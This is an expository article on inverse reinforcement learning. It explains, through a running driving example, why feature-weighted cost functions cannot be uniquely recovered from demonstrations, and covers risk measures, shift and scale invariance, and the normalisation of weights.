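# Inverse Reinforcement Learning with an Unknown Cost Function: Learning Feature Weights from Demonstrations

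## What does it mean to learn a cost function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the cost an agent is trying to minimise from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody writes down the cost and an algorithm searches for behaviour that keeps it low. Researchers in machine learning, control engineering and economics study versions of the inverse problem, mostly because behaviour is often easy to record while the cost behind it is hard to write down.

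Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Plenty of people drive well, but hardly any of them could say how much weight they give each factor. Engineers who need these weights tend to adjust them by hand until the machine behaves acceptably, which is much harder than demonstrating good driving.

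### The decision problem

Most work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state x (for a driver, the positions and speeds of the nearby cars) and the agent takes an action u, such as braking or changing lane. The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state, depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. A cost function C(x,u) assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to keep that number low. Much of the literature uses a reward instead, which is a cost with its sign reversed, so any result about rewards converts into one about costs.

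A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later costs count for less: a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. The expected cost of a policy is the average discounted total that it runs up,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(xₜ,uₜ) ],

and an optimal policy makes J as small as possible. Finding one is the forward problem.

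### A cost built from features

Searching over every conceivable cost function is hopeless with a limited record, so a common approach fixes the ingredients in advance. A feature is a measurable quantity of a state and action, and φ(x,u) is the list of all k features. The cost is a weighted sum of them:

C(x,u) = c·φ(x,u) = c₁φ₁(x,u) + … + cₖφₖ(x,u).

The numbers c₁ to cₖ are the feature weights. The features are known and the weights are not.

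Suppose a driver comes up behind another car and has three options. Each option has two features, closeness to the car ahead and speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver's true weights are 3 on closeness and −1 on speed. The speed weight is negative because this driver likes to go fast, so higher speed lowers the cost.

| Option | Closeness | Speed | Cost (3 × closeness − speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
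| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The driver picks C, the slow option that leaves a wide gap. An observer sees the options and the driver's choice, but not the last column.

When decisions follow one another, the linear form brings a large simplification. Substitute it into the expected cost, and the weights, being constants, come out of the expectation:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c·φ(xₜ,uₜ) ]
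= c · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(xₜ,uₜ) ] = c·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. Suppose the driver faces the same menu at every step and always takes C, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sum to 10, so the feature expectations are (1, 2) and the expected cost is 3 × 1 − 2 = 1.

Given the weights, a policy's cost therefore depends only on its k feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with one feature for each block of 16 by 16. A policy on this grid prescribes an action in each of 16,384 cells, but its cost depends on only 64 numbers. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same cost under every choice of weights. The observer can estimate these expectations without knowing the weights by adding up the discounted features along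 each demonstration (a recorded choice or sequence of states and actions) and averaging over the demonstrations.

### The inverse problem and the zero cost

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem by removing the reward from a Markov decision process. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The observer also has either the agent's full policy or, more realistically, a set of demonstrations, and must find the reward that best explains the observed behaviour. The field calls the observed agent the expert, although Abbeel and Ng assume only that it is trying to optimise something and may not succeed.

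More than one cost function can "best explain" the same behaviour. If both of the driver's weights are zero, options A, B and C all cost 0, so C is a cheapest option and the zero cost fits the observed choice perfectly. It would have fitted A or B just as well. In the sequential case, c = 0 gives J(π) = 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal. More data cannot rule out this cost function, because any demonstration is optimal under it.

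This difficulty dates from the start of the field. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the machine-learning form of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credited him with noticing that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell, who in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, a set that always includes the all-zero reward.

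Excluding the zero cost function still leaves many others that fit the choice of C. Weights of 1 on closeness and 0 on speed give costs of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, while weights of 0 on closeness and 1 on speed give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. C has the lowest cost in both cases. The second pair of weights describes a driver who dislikes speed and does not mind tailgating. Both parts of that description are wrong, but the single choice of C does not rule it out.

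### Kalman's question

Control engineers reached the same problem more than thirty years before Russell. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance indices (total costs), if any, make a given control law (policy) optimal. He answered it for a narrow class of problems: linear dynamics with constant coefficients, a constant linear control law, measurable state variables, a single control variable, and a quadratic cost.

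Within that class, he found that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. The return difference measures how strongly the feedback loop suppresses the effects of variation in the system's components. A stable controller of this kind therefore minimises some quadratic cost exactly when its feedback never makes those effects worse. Behaviour can fail this test, in which case no cost in the class makes it optimal.

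The claim that an agent is minimising some cost is empty until somebody specifies which costs are allowed, for example by fixing a list of features. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that with a free choice of loss function one can call any control system optimal, even an unstable one. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) later showed that adding a single term to the quadratic cost, one that multiplies state by control, is enough to make every linear system with nondynamic feedback (feedback that depends only on the current state) optimal for some cost of that form.

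Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply Kalman's question to people. Engineers had long described the human operator of a vehicle as "optimalizing" without being able to say what the operator optimised, so they developed a method for computing the weights of the performance index from mathematical models of human control. They called the data inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with the hypothesis. They also noted that the same behaviour can be optimal under cost functions of quite different shapes. For Gaussian signals, a predictor that minimises the mean squared error also does best under any criterion that penalises positive and negative errors equally and grows with the size of the error. An observer therefore couldn't tell from its predictions whether its user minds large errors especially or minds all errors in proportion to their size.

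The ambiguity remains in linear control, where different cost weights can lead to the same feedback gain. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) defines such weights as "equivalent" and characterises the set of them for systems subject to random jumps.

### What the answer is for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the learned cost. People use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate the expert, to predict its behaviour in new settings, or to learn what it cares about, and these aims require very different amounts of information.

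Imitation asks for the least. One can skip the cost entirely and train a model to map states to actions, as in ordinary supervised learning, though a replayed trajectory is no use on a motorway where the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng go through the cost, but do not need to get it right. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

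|c·μ(π) − c·μ(expert)| ≤ ε.

The learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own cost, though the paper states that its method may never recover that cost.

Weights that fit the observed choices can still give wrong predictions in a new setting. Suppose an empty lane opens up beside the driver, with closeness 0 and speed 0.7. Under the true weights it costs −0.7, and the driver takes it. Under the weights (0, 1), which fitted the original choice perfectly, the lane costs 0.7 against 0.2 for C, so the observer wrongly predicts that the driver will not move. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument for learning rewards, which is that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward carries over. That seems right for the true reward, but the empty lane shows that it does not hold for every reward that fits the old data.

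Economists have relied on this kind of transfer for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied. Fitting a curve to past data therefore could not show what a tax cut would do. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same consumers would behave under other rates. Rawat and Rust also cite a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. They report that its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

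Learning what the expert cares about is the most demanding aim. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir distinguished it from learning a policy, and gave preference elicitation as an example where knowing the rewards is a goal in itself. In the empty-lane example, an observer using the weights (1, 0) gives the lane a cost of 0 and C a cost of 0.1. The observer correctly predicts that the driver will move over, but wrongly believes that the driver is indifferent to speed. Good predictions are evidence for a set of weights, but rather weak evidence if the new settings don't test the doubtful weight.

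The choice of aim also affects how to score a method. Arora and Doshi warn against measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one, since adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting the states in which the learned and true policies differ can also mislead, because a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They prefer to measure the difference between the two policies' values under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error. This measure works only in tests where the experimenter already knows the true reward.

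### Two models of how the expert chooses

To infer costs from choices, the observer needs an assumption about how costs produce choices. The simplest is that the expert is an exact minimiser, which always chooses the option with the lowest cost. In a sequential problem, this means minimising the immediate cost plus the expected discounted cost of everything that follows. Such an agent generally has a single best action in each state and takes it every time. Real drivers do not behave like this. If the same driver chooses C on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same options, an observer who assumes exact minimisation has to conclude that B and C have exactly the same cost.

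A softmin agent chooses each option with a probability that falls as its cost rises:

P(i) = exp(−β Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−β Cⱼ).

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the agent favours lower-cost options. At β = 0 it ignores cost and picks at random. As β grows, its behaviour approaches that of the exact minimiser. With the true weights and β = 1, the driver takes A about 13% of the time, B 33% and C 54%. At β = 5 the driver takes C about 92% of the time and almost never takes A.

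The zero cost fits any behaviour if the agent is an exact minimiser, but a softmin agent with zero cost would choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Under the softmin model, a long enough record of a driver who takes C in 54% of cases therefore refutes the zero cost. The kind of data is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumption about how the agent chooses. When researchers call a cost identified, they always mean that behaviour determines it uniquely under some assumed model of choice.

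Rawat and Rust trace the softmin formula through two literatures that explain it differently. In machine learning, the agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so it mixes its actions on purpose. In economics, the agent optimises exactly but responds to things the observer cannot see, so its choices only look random from outside. With the right assumption about how those unseen influences are distributed, both versions give the same choice probabilities. The observer therefore cannot tell from how often the driver picks each option whether an occasional B was a lapse or had a good reason that the observer missed.

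## Why can a cost be shifted and rescaled without changing the choice?

A cost function affects behaviour only through comparisons between options. The driver's options A, B and C cost 1.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Adding 2 to each gives 3.5, 2.6 and 2.1, and multiplying the original costs by 10 gives 15, 6 and 1. C has the lowest cost in all three cases, so an observer who sees only the choice of C cannot tell these cost functions apart.

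When the cost of each option is known, much more drastic changes also leave the choice the same. For example, cubing the three costs keeps them in the same order. If the costs are uncertain, the agent must reduce each option's spread of possible costs to one number before it can compare the options, and some ways of doing so are sensitive to shifts or to scale.

### Expected cost

Suppose the driver is stuck behind a lorry. Staying there has a certain cost of 6. Overtaking has a cost of 0 if the road ahead is clear and 10 if it is not, each with probability one half. The expected cost of overtaking is 5, so an agent that minimises expected cost overtakes.

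Write Zᵤ for the uncertain cost of option u, and replace it with λZᵤ + a, where λ is greater than zero and both numbers are the same for every option. By the linearity of expectation,

E[λZᵤ + a] = λE[Zᵤ] + a.

If option u has an expected cost no higher than option v's, this remains true after multiplying both costs by a positive number λ and adding a constant a to each. The converse also holds, because subtracting a and dividing by λ recovers the original costs. The old and new costs therefore have the same minimisers, including any ties.

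The same constant must be added to the cost of every option. If 2 were added only to the cost of overtaking, overtaking would cost 7 and not overtaking would cost 6, so the driver would not overtake.

### Coherent risk measures

A cautious driver might stay behind the lorry even though overtaking is cheaper on average. To allow for this, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, replace the expectation with a risk measure ρ, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. They assume that the expert's rule is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms that Artzner and colleagues proposed for finance in 1999:

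- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for every number a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain the axioms with an imaginary agency that requires a robot's owner to put down a deposit of ρ(Z) to cover the robot's potential costs. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit should be at least as large (monotonicity). Adding a fixed fee of 100 to the costs should raise the deposit by 100 (translation invariance). Converting the costs into another currency should convert the deposit at the same rate (positive homogeneity). Two robots working together should need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly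 (subadditivity).

The proof for expected cost now carries over with ρ in place of E:

ρ(λZᵤ + a) = ρ(λZᵤ) + a = λρ(Zᵤ) + a.

The first equality is translation invariance and the second is positive homogeneity. When λ > 0, the right-hand side ranks the options in the same order as ρ(Zᵤ), so the same option minimises both. Singh and colleagues cite these two axioms when they normalise their feature weights.

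The argument doesn't use monotonicity or subadditivity, so a rule that lacks one of them can still give the same choice after costs are shifted and rescaled. Value-at-risk at level α, the smallest cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most α, is not subadditive but satisfies the other three axioms. Majumdar and Pavone compare a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion at the same probabilities. At level 0.3 the value-at-risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the agent picks the second despite its 20% chance of a ruinous cost. Rescaling the costs would not change this choice, so an observer cannot tell from the invariance whether the expert's attitude to risk is sensible.

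### Zero and negative multipliers

The homogeneity axiom includes λ = 0, but the conclusion that rescaling preserves choices doesn't hold there. Multiplying a cost function by zero and adding a constant gives every option the same cost, so any choice minimizes it, and the original comparison can't be recovered by dividing by zero.

A negative λ reverses the preferences of anyone who minimises expected cost. With λ = −1, staying behind the lorry has a cost of −6 and overtaking has an expected cost of −5, so a driver who previously overtook now stays behind.

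With other coherent measures, a negative λ may reverse a risk-averse agent's choice or leave it unchanged, depending on the options. For example, an agent that looks only at the worst case compares 6 with 10 and stays behind the lorry. After the sign change, it compares −6 with 0, the worse of 0 and −10, and again stays behind the lorry. Subadditivity guarantees only that ρ(−Z) is at least −ρ(Z), and the two can differ whenever Z is uncertain.

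### The von Neumann–Morgenstern precedent

Economists have known a version of this result since the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

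Uniqueness adds a converse to the proof above. If the observer can see the agent's choices between all possible gambles, no other change to the utility function goes unnoticed. To see why, suppose a driver is indifferent between arriving late for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of a crash and a 99% chance of arriving on time. In terms of cost,

cost(late) = 0.01 × cost(crash) + 0.99 × cost(on time).

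Suppose a driver is indifferent between arriving late for certain and taking a 1% chance of a crash with a 99% chance of arriving on time. If arriving on time costs 0 and a crash costs 100, arriving late must cost 1. Doubling every cost and adding 20 gives 20, 220 and 22, and the driver is still indifferent. The observer can therefore choose two of the costs freely, much as the makers of a thermometer choose its zero and the size of a degree, and the agent's choices then determine the rest. Cubing the costs doesn't change the choice when all the costs are certain, but it can when there is risk. Cubing the original costs would make late arrival cost 1 and a crash cost a million, so the gamble would have an expected cost of 10,000 and the driver would no longer be indifferent.

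### Decision rules that are sensitive to shifts or scale

The theorem applies to the quantity that the agent averages. If the agent first transforms the cost, or compares options by something other than an average, shifting or rescaling the cost may change the choice.

| Rule | What the agent minimises | Add a constant | Multiply by λ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Z] | Same choice | Same choice |
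| Conditional value-at-risk | Average of the worst share α of costs | Same choice | Same choice |
| Worst case | Largest possible cost | Same choice | Same choice |
| Entropic risk | (1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)], with θ > 0 | Same choice | Choice can change |
| Mean-variance | E[Z] + κ Var[Z], with κ > 0 | Same choice | Choice can change |
| Power of a non-negative cost | E[Zᵖ], for example with p = 2 | Choice can change | Same choice |
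| Fixed threshold | Probability that Z exceeds t | Choice can change | Choice can change |

The first three rules are coherent. Conditional value-at-risk lies between the other two, since it equals the expected cost at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero.

Entropic risk is the most important exception, because researchers use it a great deal for sequential problems. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as the only risk measure that admits a dynamic programming decomposition, which lets an algorithm work backwards one step at a time. Set the risk parameter θ to 1 and return to the lorry. The sure cost of 6 has an entropic risk of 6. The gamble has an entropic risk of

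ln[(e⁰ + e¹⁰)/2] ≈ 9.31,

so the driver stays behind the lorry. Now multiply all the costs by 0.05. The sure cost becomes 0.3 and the gamble becomes an even chance of 0 or 0.5, with an entropic risk of

ln[(e⁰ + e⁰·⁵)/2] ≈ 0.281.

This is below 0.3, so the driver overtakes.

An approximation in *RASR* (2022) helps explain the reversal. When the risk parameter θ is small, entropic risk is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance (the paper works with rewards, so the second term there has a minus sign). Multiplying the costs by 0.05 divides the mean by 20 but the variance by 400. The variance then has little effect, and the agent chooses the gamble for its lower average cost. When the costs are instead ten times the original ones, the agent would accept a sure cost of up to about 99.3 to avoid an even gamble on 0 or 100. Singh and colleagues consider this pattern a weakness of entropic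 risk as a model of people, because an agent that is slightly cautious about moderate costs becomes absurdly cautious about large ones.

The exact relation is that ρ(λZ) at parameter θ equals λ × ρ(Z) at parameter λθ. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) applies it to traders, whose effective risk aversion changes, not just the size of their risk, when they scale all their positions up or down. An observer who knows θ can therefore learn something about the scale of the cost from behaviour. If θ is unknown, the scale can't be determined, because doubling every cost and halving θ predicts exactly the same choices. The inverse temperature of a softmin agent can compensate in a similar way. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by saying that it amounts to a change of units. An entropic agent is consistent with that idea as long as θ, which has units of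 one over cost, is converted along with the costs.

Entropic value-at-risk, a close relative of entropic risk, avoids the problem. Its definition optimises over the risk parameter, so rescaling the cost changes the best parameter value but not the ranking of the options. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classes entropic value-at-risk as coherent, although entropic risk is not.

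None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern. Minimising entropic risk is the same as minimising the expectation of exp(θZ). Shifting or rescaling that exponential doesn't change the choice, but rescaling Z inside it can.

Mean-variance fails for the same reason as entropic risk. With κ = 0.1, the lorry scores 6 and overtaking scores 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Multiplying the costs by 0.05 changes the scores to 0.3 and about 0.256, so the driver overtakes. Majumdar and Pavone also say that mean-variance does not satisfy translation invariance, but this appears to be a mistake, because adding a constant to a cost raises its mean by that amount and leaves its variance unchanged.

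They are right that the rule violates monotonicity. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four cases. The first never costs more than the second, but with κ = 1 it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375, so the robot wrongly chooses the second. If all the costs are divided by 10, the scores become about 0.263 and 0.282, and the robot correctly chooses the first. An observer who didn't know the units of the robot's cost could not predict which controller it would run.

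Squaring a non-negative cost has the opposite effect. Multiplying the cost by λ multiplies every option's expected squared cost by λ², so the choice stays the same, but adding a constant can change it. The expected squared cost is 36 for staying behind the lorry and 50 for overtaking, so the driver stays. Adding 10 to every cost before squaring changes these to 256 and 250, so the driver overtakes.

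Shifting or rescaling the cost can change the choice when the threshold is fixed. Suppose the driver wants only to avoid costs above 8. Staying behind the lorry never costs more than 8, while overtaking does half the time, so the driver stays behind. If every cost is doubled or increased by 3, staying behind always costs more than 8, while overtaking still does so only half the time, so the driver overtakes. Changing the threshold in the same way as the costs would restore the original choice, but an engineer who writes a fixed limit into a specification has also fixed the cost's zero and unit.

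The axioms come from finance, and Majumdar and Pavone recommend them as standards of reasonable risk assessment for robots. In inverse reinforcement learning, the axioms must describe how an expert behaves. A person who weighs small and large losses differently may violate positive homogeneity without being foolish, and the scale of that person's costs would then affect their choices.

### Repeated decisions

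In a sequential problem the constant a falls on each step, so its effect depends on how many steps there are. If every episode lasts T steps and costs are undiscounted, each policy pays Ta more than before. In an endless discounted problem each policy pays an extra

a + γa + γ²a + … = a/(1 − γ),

or 10a when the discount factor is 0.9. Either way, the addition is the same for all policies and does not affect the comparison.

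Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the discounted case for rewards that depend on the state. For any positive α and any constant c, the rewards R and αR + c have the same optimal policies under all possible actions, transition probabilities and discount factors. They compare choosing between the two rewards to choosing between dollars and cents, and remove the ambiguity by shifting and rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Two rewards have the same standard form if and only if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment. An observer who can watch the agent under all conceivable conditions can therefore determine the reward up to shift and scale, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

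Adding a constant to the cost of every step can change the choice when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose a driver can reach the same destination by a route of 5 road segments that cost 2 each or a route of 8 segments that cost 1 each. The totals are 10 and 8, so the driver takes the 8-segment route. Adding 1 to the cost of every segment changes the totals to 15 and 16, so the driver takes the 5-segment route instead.

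This is normal in route choice, where a trip ends when the traveller arrives and researchers usually leave out discounting. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only if the horizon is fixed or something else controls the length of the episode. Subtracting a constant can cause a worse problem by making some costs negative. Subtracting 1.5 from the cost of each segment in the example leaves the low-cost segments at −0.5. If the network allows it, a driver can then lower the total without limit by driving in circles and never arriving. Tran and colleagues have to exclude such cycles for their route-choice model to make sense.

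The two results are compatible because Amin and Singh add their constant in every state, including any state the agent stays in after finishing its task. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 per step only while the agent is on the road raises the total cost of the short route by about 4.1 and that of the long route by about 5.7. If the constant continues forever after arrival, it adds 10 to both. A constant that stops at the destination penalizes travel time. It acts as a weight on the number of steps, and an observer may want to learn a driver's dislike of long trips.

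Rescaling the cost leaves the choice unchanged, whatever the length of the trip. For example, doubling the cost of every segment doubles the total cost of every route, so someone minimising expected cost still takes the same one.

Both invariances also hold when risk over time is treated more carefully. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a one-step risk measure repeatedly: the agent assesses the last cost, adds the result to the cost before it, assesses that sum, and so on back to the present. If each one-step measure is coherent, a common factor and the constants can be moved outside every nested assessment. With a fixed number of steps, the constants again add up to the same amount for every policy.

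### The sign of the cost

Excluding negative multipliers fixes the sign of the cost only if we assume that the expert is trying to keep the cost low. Suppose a second driver has true weights of −3 on closeness and 1 on speed. This driver enjoys tailgating and hates going fast, and gives options A, B and C costs of −1.5, −0.6 and −0.1. But the driver always chooses the option with the highest cost, and so picks C. An agent that maximises the negated cost behaves exactly like one that minimises the original in every situation, so watching the two drivers on more roads would not distinguish them.

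The perverse driver is implausible, but it is hard to say what in the data rules out such a driver. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this problem. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward into a policy. Without assumptions about the planner, even an observer who knows the person's policy and the environment completely cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner produces that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

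The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and consider three absurd explanations of the same policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other action, and greedily maximises it.
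- The person gets the negative of that reward and greedily minimises it.

All three are short. Any correct explanation already contains a program for the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to such a program, so its length must be close to the minimum. The perverse driver is also close to the minimum, since negating both the planner and the reward adds very little. These results hold for programming languages in which these operations are short. Somebody could design a language that gives the sensible explanation a one-symbol name, but they would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

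To show that favouring simple explanations is misleading, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the shortest one. They conjecture that it is, and give informal support. A sensible account of a person has to state how strong each bias is, and even a familiar bias such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence what one will pay) appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people consider irrational also varies between cultures, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. Centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

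The conjecture is the weakest part of the case, and nobody has proved or disproved it. A sensible explanation is long, but the shortest program for the behaviour may also be very long, so the explanation is not necessarily longer. If people really do pursue goals in a biased way, a description of those goals and biases could be the shortest program. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that description and would be slightly longer. However, a sensible explanation also specifies how far each action falls short of the person's goals. The policy alone does not contain that information, and nobody has found a short procedure for deriving it.

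Another reply, which only partly succeeds, is that the same argument would wrongly discredit the preference for simple laws in science. Scientists use that preference successfully, even though one could also "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens. The comparison is limited because much of science aims at prediction, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not dispute that simplicity helps to predict what a person will do. Their problem arises when the observer wants to divide correct predictions into what the person wants and how the person goes wrong. Physicists do face a similar division, though, when they ask what would have happened under other starting conditions.

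An observer who asks people what they want must also assume that they mostly mean what they say about their goals. Speech is behaviour too. Somebody who says "I should be exercising" while watching television seems to want to exercise, but a planner that always picks the worst action could produce the same words. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them. They believe that people share many of these assumptions, since people so often agree in their judgements of one another.

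The reversed sign is harder to dismiss than the conjecture because the problem arises whether or not the sensible explanation is close to the minimum. Even a small difference in length can matter under the usual simplicity prior, where each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A 10-bit penalty for the negation would make the perverse driver about a thousand times less likely. But the size of the penalty, and even which of the two versions incurs it, depends on the programming language, and no amount of driving data will change the penalty.

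Most inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. They assume that the expert minimises its cost, either exactly or with random errors. This rules out the perverse driver and the one who wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the driver whose only goal is to do whatever the policy prescribes, but a short list of features such as closeness and speed usually will, because no weighted sum of them equals 0 for every action the driver takes and 1 for every other action. The assumption seems safe enough for a commuter choosing a gap in traffic, but it is much less safe for someone who gambles, procrastinates or smokes while trying to quit, because an observer who assumes minimisation will treat the lapse as a preference.

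## When can the weights be taken as non-negative and summing to one?

Many shifted and rescaled versions of a cost lead to the same choices, so an observer needs a rule, called a normalisation, for choosing one before reporting any numbers. The most common normalisation for feature weights requires them to be non-negative and sum to one. Such weights lie on the simplex, which is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two features and a triangle for three.

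Singh and colleagues argue in one sentence that shift invariance lets them absorb negative signs into the features, and that with scale invariance they can then assume "without loss of generality" that the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a feature φ has a negative weight −w and never takes a value above M. Then

−wφ = w(M − φ) − wM.

The engineer replaces a feature φ that has negative weight −w with the feature M − φ, which has positive weight w. This leaves a term −wM that is the same for every option and every outcome, so the engineer can drop it by translation invariance. After doing this for every negative weight, the engineer divides the cost by the sum of the weights, which leaves the choice unchanged by positive homogeneity. The division is impossible only if all the weights are zero, and researchers want to exclude that cost anyway.

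The driver in the running example has weights of 3 on closeness and −1 on speed. Speed never exceeds 1, so the new feature is slowness, defined as 1 − speed:

3 × closeness − speed = 3 × closeness + slowness − 1.

Dropping the −1 gives options A, B and C costs of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1. The weights are now 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 4, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and costs of 0.625, 0.4 and 0.275. C still has the lowest cost. Changing the sign of the feature and its weight together changes the cost only by a constant, whereas multiplying the whole cost function by −1 can reverse an expert's choice.

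The shift is not necessary. An engineer could instead use negated speed as the feature, with a weight of 1, which reproduces the original cost exactly and leaves no constant to drop. M − φ has the advantage of never being negative, and Singh and colleagues assume a non-negative cost. Negated speed is safer when the expert's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because dropping a constant from every step then changes the relative cost of long and short trips.

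Dividing by the total also needs care if the expert makes errors. At β = 1, replacing the original costs with the normalised ones changes how often a softmin driver takes A, B and C from 13%, 33% and 54% to about 27%, 34% and 39%. Raising β to 4 restores the original frequencies. An observer who estimates β along with the weights can therefore use the simplex without restricting the behaviour the model can represent, but fixing β at 1 as well makes an assumption about how erratic the driver is.

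Singh and colleagues have a practical reason for wanting the weights to sum to one. They don't know the probabilities the expert assigns to the possible outcomes, so their equations contain products of an unknown probability and an unknown weight, and they solve for these products. Since the probabilities sum to one, adding up a feature's products over all outcomes gives its weight. They can then get an outcome's probability by adding up its products over all features, but only because the weights also sum to one.

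### Knowing the signs in advance

Any non-zero cost can be rescaled to have non-negative weights that sum to one, provided the sign of each feature is chosen to suit it. The engineer must choose these signs before learning the weights, for example by deciding whether to use speed or slowness as a feature.

Suppose the engineer guesses wrong and requires non-negative weights on closeness and speed. Every point on this simplex fits the driver's choice of C, which has both the lowest closeness and the lowest speed. Now suppose the driver chooses between two empty lanes, both with closeness 0, where traffic moves at speeds of 0.7 and 0.9, and takes the faster one. Any positive weight on speed predicts the slower lane, so only the weights (1, 0) are consistent with the choice, and they make the two lanes tie. The engineer would report that the driver doesn't care about speed. A weight of exactly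 zero is therefore a reason to check whether the feature was entered with the wrong sign.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives a small example in which the sign assumption alone produces a unique answer. An expert chooses two numbers x₁ and x₂, where x₁ must be at least 0 and x₂ at most x₁, to minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. The expert picks (0, 0). The expert could have reduced x₂, which would have lowered the cost if c₂ were positive, so c₂ is at most 0. The expert could also have raised both numbers by the same amount, so c₁ + c₂ is at least 0. Infinitely many weights satisfy both conditions, including (1, 0), (1, −0.5) and (1, −1). If the weights must also be non-negative and sum to one, only (1, 0) is left. The weights then appear to be identified, but if the true weights are (1, −0.5), the answer is wrong, and repeated observations of the same choice would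 not reveal the mistake.

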